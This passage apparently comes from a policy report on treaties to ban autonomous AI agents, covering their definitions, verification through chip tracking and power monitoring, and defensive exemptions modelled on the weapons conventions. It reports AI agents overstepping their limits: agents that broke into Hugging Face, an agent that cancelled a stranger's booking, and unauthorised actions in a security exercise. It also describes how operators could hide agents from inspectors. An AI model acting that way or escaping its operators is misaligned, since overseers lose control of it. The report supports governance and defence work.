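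Aguirre's definition of autonomy also covers systems that somebody "can easily" make autonomous, so a company could not escape the rules by selling a model without the harness that runs it in a loop. But many models sold only for answering questions would also count as autonomous. In 2025 Aguirre gave GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy, but regulators would find it hard to put the models behind today's agents in the same category.

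Aguirre's rules are stricter for systems that are strong in more of the three properties. If a system is strong in two, its developer must register it before training, then pass independent audits and show that the risk of major harm is acceptably low before releasing it. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training starts. The developer must later guarantee a limit on the risk and include a kill switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of failure and a good reason to believe it.

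Aguirre's proposal is mostly a licensing system. It would prohibit a model outright only if training it took more than 10^27 FLOP or running it took more than 10^20 FLOP per second, and states could agree to raise those caps. The *Keep the Future Human* website is blunter, saying that systems combining the three properties "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure".

The cap on running speed would be a poor way to limit the number of agents. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person. Dividing the cap by those figures gives between 10,000 and 100,000 agents working together at human speed. He also estimates that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length, needed about 10^20 FLOP per second to match human speed on one set of puzzles. The cap might therefore allow either a huge group of simple agents or a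 single agent that reasons at length.

Aguirre would back up the licences with liability. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems could apply for ordinary liability. Aguirre also thinks it would be wise to forbid some systems as inherently dangerous, such as those that replicate and evolve or are designed to escape confinement.

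One weakness of the proposal as a universal rule is that, although every country would have the same duties, those with the most dangerous systems would mostly supervise themselves. The authority with power over a developer approves its systems for training, so the US government would judge American systems and the Chinese government would judge Chinese ones.

### Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's paper on its draft treaty. The paper defines superintelligence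 as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

Article I of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It forbids every party to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI) "by any means", or to try to. Because nobody knows how close anyone is to building ASI, it also forbids "activities that materially advance toward ASI". Parties must support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent such work in countries outside the treaty.

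This wording would restrict a wide range of research and computing, but Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications they consider safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on existing models, so a ban on superintelligence would not have stopped them, although it might keep future rogue agents from becoming much more capable.

The phrase "materially advance" would cause disputes. If a better harness can double a model's score on programming problems, an engineer who improves harnesses may be advancing the development of superintelligence without training a model. The treaty would have to specify whether that work is legal.

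### One coding agent, four definitions

Suppose a software company tells an agent on Friday evening to move an old payroll program to a new database by Saturday evening. The agent can write and run code, spend up to $2,000 on rented servers and start copies of itself to share the work. An engineer could stop all the copies from a phone, but is asleep.

| Proposed ban | Would the payroll agent be legal? | Reason |
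|---|---|---|
| Sovereign agents | Yes | The engineer can stop it, and it does not choose its own goals |
| Fully autonomous agents | No on the strict reading, perhaps on the loose one | It writes and runs new code |
| Systems above Aguirre's caps | Yes, with the right approval | It is strong in two or three properties |
| Superintelligence | Yes | It does not outperform people at everything |

The agent can already acquire resources, multiply and coordinate with its copies, which are three of the seven capabilities on the think tank's list. It lacks the two that would make it sovereign. If the engineer cancels the job on Saturday but one copy keeps working on a server the company cannot reach, that copy has gone rogue, though its only goal is still to finish the payroll program. It would count as persistent under the definition, so a ban on sovereign agents would still not apply.

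The money and the copies don't affect the agent's level under Mitchell and colleagues' scheme. If the company replaced the agent's ability to write code with a ready-made tool for starting copies, the agent would drop to the fourth level and become legal, even though it could still copy itself.

Under Aguirre's rules, the agent is clearly autonomous, and it is strong in intelligence if it programs as well as an expert. A regulator might call it narrow based on the product, which the company uses only for software, or general based on the underlying model, which can also draft contracts and explain blood tests. Either classification would require registration and audits, but the general one would also require approval before training and a guaranteed limit on risk.

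Whether the ban on superintelligence applies depends more on the agent's task. If the company told the same agent to invent a better way of training AI models, it might violate Article I.

### Banning agents by purpose

The chemical and biological weapons conventions avoid some of these problems with the general purpose criterion. Applied to agents, it would make every agent illegal unless its owner ran it for a permitted purpose, such as accounting or medical research. This rule would allow useful agents and cover new designs without an amendment.

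A ban would be much harder to apply to AI agents than to nerve agents, which have few peaceful uses. Almost anyone with an AI agent has a good explanation for having it, unlike a government caught with ten tonnes of sarin. Some peaceful uses require autonomy. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, points out that driverless cars must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult a person.

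Chlorine is a closer comparison because, like AI agents, it has many peaceful uses. Inspectors can check whether a stock of chlorine is the right size for its stated purpose, but counting copies of software tells them little, since an owner can go from one running copy to a thousand within a day and shut them all down before an inspection.

Permissions might be a better test. A payroll agent needs access to salary records but not to a power station's controls. Liu recommends that organisations document which tools an agent can use, which actions need approval and what its passwords give it access to. Inspectors could compare that document with the agent's stated purpose. But the owner could change the permissions after the inspectors left, and this would be easier than turning a tank of chlorine into a weapon, which requires some equipment.

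An agent can serve a peaceful purpose by harmful means. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a man who asked an agent to move him up a gym's waiting list. The agent exploited a flaw in the booking system to cancel a stranger's reservation. Scientific American reported that agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions on the open internet while attempting a cybersecurity exercise for the UK's AI Security Institute.

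In both cases the people in charge had a legitimate purpose, as did OpenAI when it was testing its models in July. A ban based on purpose could therefore work against people who use agents as weapons, but it would do little about agents that escape control unless it also limited what legal agents could do.

### What the great powers could accept

Of the possible bans, one on sovereign agents would require the United States and China to give up the least, because a government gains little from an agent it cannot direct. Both countries also have a reason to fear such agents. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) raises the possibility that a self-sustaining AI could draw two nuclear-armed states into war, as has long been feared of other third parties.

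American politicians already show some interest in keeping AI systems under control. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* opposes a bill that would force companies to build kill switches into their AI systems, but acknowledges that the effort has bipartisan support. A few governments might still want to release self-spreading agents as cyber weapons, though they would risk damaging their own networks.

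A universal ban on agents that their operators cannot turn off would let every country keep the agents it can turn off. The United States, for example, could still use agents to hunt rogue ones. This would avoid the unfairness of a two-tier regime, but it would not reduce the number of agents that might escape. Developers do not intend to lose control of their agents, so banning loss of control would prevent accidents only if it made developers more careful.

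A ban on superintelligence would also not take away any product people use now. But the great powers would lose more in the long run, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Governments that expect superintelligence to bring military dominance may find it harder to give up than a few existing tools.

Great powers might accept Aguirre's licences because each would mainly license its own developers. How much danger the licences removed would depend on whether anyone could honestly guarantee that a capable agent was safe, and whether a government would refuse a licence to its own army.

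A ban based on the strict reading of Mitchell and colleagues would do more to prevent accidents like the one in July. If OpenAI's agents had been unable to write and run code, they would have found it much harder to break into another company's computers. But the great powers would have to give up coding agents, which are among the most useful kinds for both business and cyber warfare. A broader ban on every agent that acts over many steps without approval would remove most of the remaining danger, but it would also prohibit driverless cars and household agents.

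A combined ban on sovereign agents and superintelligence would be the easiest to agree on. The United States and China could adopt it without switching off any agent they now use, so another accident like OpenAI's would remain possible.

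## Checking that no state runs banned agents

Governments are unlikely to give up something as useful as AI agents unless they can tell whether their rivals have done the same. The most detailed plan for checking an AI treaty is the draft agreement on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It would bind the United States and China to the same prohibition as everyone else. But its checks are mostly designed to catch people training new models, and people can build agents without training a new model.

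### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. A developer who plans to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about four times the limit for a single run.

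Inspectors cannot enforce the limits unless they know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips must be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and put them under inspection, although the smallest are expected to take up to two years, according to an appendix. New chips would be easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Taiwan would find it hard to join because its status is disputed, so the proposal is to copy the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

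Inspectors could monitor the declared sites with cameras, power meters and devices built into the chips. They could also re-run some of the computations to check them against the owner's declaration. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn the chips off.

The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Parties may not fund, teach or publish banned research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and their auditors might work inside some organisations. The authors think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total.

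The draft does not settle whether engineers could keep improving harnesses. Its research rules mainly cover training methods, which it defines to exclude techniques such as prompting that do not change the model itself. But the accompanying commentary says the ban would have to include advances in inference algorithms.

Every party accepts the same prohibition, but at first only the United States and China govern it. They form an Executive Council that appoints the head of the technical body that carries out the agreement. Either country can veto that body's decisions, and amendments take effect as soon as both agree. The technical body must pass everything it learns to these two countries, but not to anyone else. Brazil would have to obey the same limits as the United States without a vote on them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting where advanced AI is developed,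 and the council could admit more members later. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets every member compete for a seat on its council.

### What sixteen chips could train

The limit of 16 chips is low enough to make illegal training very slow. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. If 16 of them run at 40% of that speed, the time they need to reach 10^22 FLOP is

10^22 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days

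Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24, because they assume 50% utilization and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed.

The limit on further training is easier to break. Sixteen chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in six months at the slower speed and in about 73 days at the faster one. This matters for agents because developers use further training to make existing models better at using tools.

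Larger clusters are much faster but harder to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible data centres of different sizes are. The table combines its findings with the draft's timetable and the slower of the two training speeds.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When the draft expects to register it | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
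| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Day 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Exempt, but year 2 for anything larger | Almost nothing |

A fixed limit on training also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The draft uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, and 16 hidden chips could reach in under seven months a level of capability that would take them five years today.

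Progress may be much faster than that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16- to 60-fold improvements per year among models from 2023 to 2025. It predicted about a 20-fold improvement for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. At 20-fold a year, the 16 chips would need less than five days after two years. The post measured how little compute developers needed to reach a level that somebody else had already reached, which is what a cheat would be trying to do. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the estimate was too high but agreed that threefold was too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

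All these rates come from years when companies could experiment freely. The draft's research ban is meant to lower them, and the cap on training might help. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI by University of Chicago researchers, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop. A treaty would deny that computing power to anyone who obeyed it.

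A rich state could also train on many small clusters at once. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent conference papers describes simulations by Robi Rahman in which a developer passed 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, split into groups too small to trigger monitoring. A government that feared falling behind might spend that much even if a company found it too expensive.

### Why running a model is harder to police

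Scher and colleagues expect controls on running dangerous models to be more invasive than controls on training them. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously need such controls. The agents that broke into Hugging Face eleven months later ran on models that OpenAI had already trained.

Each turn of an agent's loop uses the chips in a data centre in much the same way as a question from a person using an AI service. The loop itself takes so little computing that it can run on a laptop in another country. An inspector at the data centre would therefore see only a model answering questions.

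Some of the best ways to detect training do not work for agents. The draft suggests connecting chips with slow cables, so that a site can run models but not train them. Such a site could still run agents. Training also makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Running an agent does not produce this pattern.

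Inspectors also can't count copies of a model the way they count chemical artillery shells, because anyone can copy its weights, the numbers that training produced, and leave the original in place. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 fit on one portable drive, and DeepSeek has published them. Other companies have published the weights of many of their models too, and Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty could not stop people from using such models. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10^24 limit by mid-2025.

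Under the draft, owners must turn off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. A ban on agents with the same rule could also shut down AI services, because inspectors might not be able to tell them apart from agents.

### How many agents a hidden cluster could run

A cluster of 16 H100s is too slow for large-scale training, but it could run many agents. Two rough calculations for DeepSeek-R1 give an idea of how many.

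The first uses speed. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, produced about 14,800 tokens per second on average. (A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) Each user received about 20 tokens per second. Two such servers could therefore serve

2 × 14,800 ÷ 20 ≈ 1,500 agents at once

A small cluster would probably do worse, because DeepSeek reached this speed by spreading the model over many servers.

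The second calculation uses memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, and the model's weights take up almost 700. Each agent also needs space for a record of what it has done, which takes about 3.5 gigabytes if the record is 50,000 tokens long, roughly the length of a short novel. The remaining 600 gigabytes or so would therefore hold about 170 agents. The owner could fit in more by moving an agent's record to ordinary memory while the agent waits for a web page to load.

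These estimates depend heavily on the model. Aguirre's figures for GPT-4 imply that the same 16 chips could run at most 16 agents at human speed, but OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100.

The draft would leave a cluster of this size unmonitored. A limit that makes illegal training take years could thus let somebody run a few hundred agents the same day. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, though they used more advanced models, which probably needed more chips. Regulators could lower the limit, but Scher and colleagues already expect a 16-chip limit to be difficult to enforce, and they assume in their timetable that nobody will ever register single chips.

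Hidden clusters could also be larger than 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 H100s, mainly by satellite, and that detection gets much harder below that size. One classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. These results assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten think even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

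Enough chips are missing to fill such sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million untraced. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

If the DeepSeek-R1 figures hold for larger clusters, each chip can run roughly 10 to 90 agents. A shipping container with 100 chips could run 1,000 to 9,000 agents. A fleet of a million agents would need at least 11,000 chips, which is about the cluster size at which satellites become useful.

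### Checks at declared sites

Inspectors have better tools at sites they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, some on the chips, some outside them and some that depend on staff, so that if a cheat defeats one layer, another might still catch them. None of the technical checks is ready for use between rival powers, and most were designed to detect training.

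Measuring electricity use is one of the more promising methods. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were unsure whether it would work against a state, which could disguise training as inference by slowing it to half speed. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way round this problem. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current, and software trained to recognise the chip's permitted work flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

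The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, so the real figure could be much higher or lower. The owner could also sabotage the system by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work. In one test, 90 seconds of secret training was enough to hide a later training run completely.

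A meter for a whole building would be cheaper and less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that such a meter could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from the regular cycle in their power use. An owner could hide most five-minute periods of training by varying the work drastically, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing power. The power data was simulated, so the method still needs a trial in a real data centre.

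Neither method is likely to detect an agent. Kimpson's software treats generating text as permitted work, and an agent's model generates text.

Chips could also report what they are running. Some, including the H100, have a sealed area that protects code and data even from the chip's owner and can issue a signed statement about the software inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that this needs more research before regulators can rely on it. The main limitation it identifies is that the protection did not yet work across several chips, whereas large training runs use thousands. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate was published. Even a perfect report would identify only the model and the software on the chip, so it would not show whether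 a laptop elsewhere was feeding the model's answers into a loop.

Inspectors could also check the model's output. Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that they can reproduce it exactly, even on a different type of Nvidia chip, if they know the details of the original set-up. Any difference would suggest that the owner had lied about the model or hidden a message in its output. Mathematical proofs could provide a similar check without a second run. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that one established kind of proof takes 803 seconds, and offers a lighter method that adds less than 1% overhead to running the model.

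Inspectors would need their own record of the traffic to be sure that the owner hands over every request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable into and out of a site. The device computes a short code from the data and sends it to the inspectors, who cannot read the data from the code. They can later ask the owner for the original data and check that it produces the same code.

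Inspectors could combine these tools to look for agents. Suppose one request in a thousand at a site comes from an illegal agent, and inspectors read 3,000 requests chosen at random. If they can always recognise an agent's request, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of finding at least one.

The difficult part is recognising an agent's request. It usually contains a list of tools and a record of earlier steps, but a cheat could rewrite it as an ordinary question that a person might also ask, such as "Which of these three web pages should I read next?" The inspectors would also read medical questions, business plans and government documents. An AI service could screen the requests and show people only the suspicious ones, much as the MIRI summary suggests for checking research bans, but the owner would have to trust the service.

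Military sites would be even harder to check. The draft allows lighter inspection of data centres that matter to national security, where a government would be most likely to run banned agents. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries may think this unfair.

### Informants and inspections on demand

Protecting whistleblowers requires no new technology, and MIRI calls it an easy first step. The draft would forbid retaliation, cancel secrecy agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to informants and their families. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and still ran for about 16 years before the first important defector came forward. A secret training run might need hundreds of people, any of whom could report it, whereas one programmer could run a few hundred agents and tell nobody.

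The draft's challenge inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but are faster. A country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, compared with about five days under the chemical treaty. Officials may search people as well as vehicles leaving the site. A country could not move a large data centre in a day, but it could delete an agent or send it abroad over the internet.

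The draft is also less equal than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no accused country can block a challenge inspection of its own sites. The draft requires all members of the Executive Council to approve such an inspection, so the United States and China could each block one of its own sites. It also limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year and lets the accused country reject individual inspectors. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would continue to watch each other independently, but Nigeria has no comparable means of watching either country.

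AI inspectors would have an advantage over chemical inspectors because very few factories can make advanced AI chips, while many around the world can make toxic chemicals. Under a treaty, inspectors could therefore track almost every new chip from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this solvable, but they expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips. They found that the eight proposals they compared focused more on monitoring known chips.

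Governments could start preparing before they agree on a ban. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Starting to track chips now would be especially useful, since inspectors cannot easily recover chips that have disappeared.

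Chip tracking and inspections might eventually stop a state from secretly running millions of AI agents, but they could not prove that it was running none. Chemical weapons inspectors similarly missed Russia's Novichok. Unlike a few grams of nerve agent, though, a few hundred hidden AI agents could multiply on their own by copying themselves onto any suitable computer they broke into.

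## Exemptions for defensive work

Inspectors could miss some illegal agents, so governments would want defences and would want to test them against real AI agents. Armies have the same problem with poison gas, since they can't be sure that a mask stops a nerve agent without testing the mask against it. The chemical and biological weapons conventions therefore ban the weapons but let members keep banned material for defensive work. The chemical convention limits the amount and provides for inspections, but the biological convention does neither.

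### A tonne of nerve agent per country

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) permits the use of toxic chemicals for "protective purposes", which it defines as those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons". An army may make sarin to test masks, detectors and antidotes, but it may not keep sarin to threaten retaliation.

The tightest limits apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the treaty's inspection rules as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, limits each country to one tonne at any time for all permitted purposes combined. A country also may not acquire more than one tonne in a year. Smaller amounts must still fit the purpose they are held for.

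The annex also limits where a country may make these chemicals.

| Place | Production limit | Defensive work allowed? | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | Within the country's tonne | Yes | Yes |
| One additional facility per country | 10 kg a year | Yes | Yes |
| Other research, medical and drug facilities | 10 kg a year each | No | Yes |
| Laboratories | Under 100 g a year each | No | No |

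A cancer laboratory can make 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical without telling the inspectors, but an army that wants 50 grams for defence must make it at a declared site. The stricter rule for armies is sensible because a defence laboratory is the easiest place to hide work on weapons.

At the small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production line may not be set up to run continuously.

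A government must describe a new facility and its equipment to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at least 180 days before it opens. Each year the government reports what the facility made, used, stored and sent elsewhere, and what it expects to make next year. Inspectors visit and may install monitoring instruments. At the 10 kg defence site, they check that the staff make only the declared chemicals, that the quantities match the stated need and that nobody diverts any. A country may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, normally with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on.

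If all 193 members kept a full tonne, the total would be less than 0.3% of the roughly 72,300 tonnes that eight countries once declared. In practice, only around two dozen countries have declared a facility for such defensive or research work. A tonne of sarin could still kill thousands of people in a crowded city, so the limit stops countries from keeping enough for a war but doesn't rule out a mass killing.

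### Biological defence without a limit

The first part of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), reprinted by National Academies Press, bans germs and toxins unless their types and quantities are justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do.) The ban sets no maximum quantity, and the treaty neither restricts defensive work to particular sites nor requires governments to declare it. A maximum would be of limited use because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample.

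The second part bans bombs, sprayers and any other device "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war, with no exception for protective work.

Most defensive research is uncontroversial. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* treats detectors, air filters, decontamination and disease surveillance as plainly benign. The article is more doubtful about "threat assessment", in which a government studies what a weapon could do, sometimes by making one. It describes a wide grey area between permitted and forbidden work.

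### The American projects revealed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects in this grey area. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, written by Brugger for the Arms Control Association, describes the projects and how officials defended them.

In Project Bacchus, the Defense Department built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts. The department did this to learn how easily others could do the same, and whether such a factory gives off signs that would help investigators find it. The factory made only harmless stand-ins for biological agents.

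In Project Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb that scatters germs. The agency feared that such bomblets were for sale and had tried and failed to buy one. Intelligence officials stressed that the model had no fuse.

The Defense Intelligence Agency also planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly modified to resist vaccines. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one. The Pentagon said that it had not yet made the strain and that it wanted to test the American vaccine against it. This plan is often called Project Jefferson, but *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003) uses that name for a larger secret programme at the contractor Battelle and elsewhere.

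The White House called all the work "fully in accordance" with the BWC. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, thought the bomblet was the clearest violation. She argued that "designed to use" in Article I refers to what a device can do, whatever its owner intends, because a country with a working device might use it under pressure.

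The wording supports Rosenberg's point that bomblets have no protective exception. But the phrase "for hostile purposes" could support an argument that the ban does not cover a model built for testing. CIA lawyers approved the project, although officials questioned its legality three times between 1999 and 2001. Bacchus is easier to defend because the factory made nothing harmful.

The projects also differed in how much they could help defenders. Rosenberg doubted that testing a bomblet would change anyone's preparations, which should assume the worst anyway. She argued that engineering new germs would also help little, because an attacker could choose from too many possibilities. Bacchus had a better justification, because if small germ factories give off recognisable signs, inspectors everywhere would benefit from knowing them.

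Secrecy made all three projects look worse. Rosenberg reports that the United States had left them out of its annual declarations to other BWC members, and that many senior American officials did not know about them. A European official told Brugger that the United States would have been the first to object if another country had done such work, and that other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own weapons work as biodefence.

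Inspections might have settled some of these doubts. The draft verification protocol would have allowed visits to randomly chosen declared biodefence facilities, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States had rejected the protocol a few weeks before the story appeared. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied that the secret projects were the reason, but said that the protocol "would make it very hard to do biodefense".

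The staff of exempt laboratories can also be a danger. Weeks after the revelations, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's main biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

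In November 2002 Rosenberg's group and eight other organisations proposed a code of conduct. It would forbid countries to build delivery devices for any reason, and ask them not to create new germs for threat assessment or hide where their defence laboratories are and what they work on. Countries could still keep sensitive results secret. The United States had once come close to this policy. In 1989 the Defense Department said that its programme was unclassified and developed no weapons, "even defensive ones", though it might classify results that exposed military weaknesses.

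### The last smallpox stocks

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Laboratories then gave up or destroyed their samples of variola, the virus that causes it. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* counts 75 laboratories with the virus in 1975 and two by 1984, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

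The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk, hold the only authorised stocks of smallpox virus. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) sets out the rules. Scientists may work with live virus only at these two sites and only with WHO's permission, and nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to produce it from DNA. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of its genome. WHO sends a team of biosafety experts to each site about every two years.

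The United States and Russia keep stocks of smallpox virus that all other countries have given up, which is a two-tier arrangement in a field covered by a universal ban. The Biological Weapons Convention gives the two countries no special right to the virus, but the World Health Organization's members let them keep it.

Supporters of destroying the remaining smallpox stocks say that scientists have the virus's full genome sequence and can make vaccines without the live virus. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, a 2011 article, adds two political arguments. If the official stocks were gone, any new case would have to be deliberate, and by keeping them the United States and Russia give other governments and terrorists an excuse to seek germ weapons.

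The first of those arguments is too strong, because old samples can turn up by accident. In June 2014 staff at a government facility in Maryland found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus. Scientists sequenced the samples, one of which was a previously unknown strain, and destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses.

Supporters of keeping the virus cite such finds as a reason to continue improving drugs and vaccines. In *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, Weinstein (2011) also argues that smallpox alters the human immune response in ways scientists barely understand, and that studying these changes may require the intact virus.

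Both sides argue from the possibility that scientists could build the virus from scratch. Researchers told WHO in 2016 that they had synthesised horsepox, a close relative. Those who want to keep the virus say this shows the world needs better treatments, while those who want to destroy it say nobody needs to store a virus that laboratories could recreate in an emergency.

Expert advice on the need for live smallpox virus has also changed. A 2010 review for WHO found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose, Asher reports. In 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought that new vaccines no longer required live virus beyond the studies already approved, but that antiviral drugs did. By October 2023 the committee considered live virus essential for its whole programme, according to a WHO report from January 2024. It cited falling immunity, advances in synthetic biology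 and outbreaks of mpox, a related disease. Some mpox patients had also developed resistance to tecovirimat, the first drug approved for smallpox.

In 1996 the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, set a date for destroying the stocks but left it to be confirmed. In 1999 and 2002 it let the two laboratories keep the virus, provided the research had a time limit. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* states that the 2024 Assembly "endorsed" keeping the stocks and plans to review the matter by 2029. But WHO's progress report for the 2025 Assembly records only that members noted the research's benefits for mpox and said it should continue.

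The exception has lasted because the holders want it and neither can easily check the other. When the Assembly debated the stocks in 2011, Dawn reported that Washington and Moscow wanted to keep them while others wanted them destroyed. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, The Independent questioned whether either country would trust the other to destroy all its stocks.

WHO's inspections now depend partly on American goodwill. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). It still let a WHO team inspect the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May, and the team found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). WHO last inspected VECTOR in November 2025, according to its *Biosafety inspection reports*.

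### A capped stock of test agents

A treaty on AI agents could include an exemption modelled on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each country could keep a small, declared and isolated set of agents only for testing defences. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five arms control and export agreements for lessons about AI and concluded that the lack of verification had undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. That finding is a good reason to copy the chemical rules rather than the biological ones.

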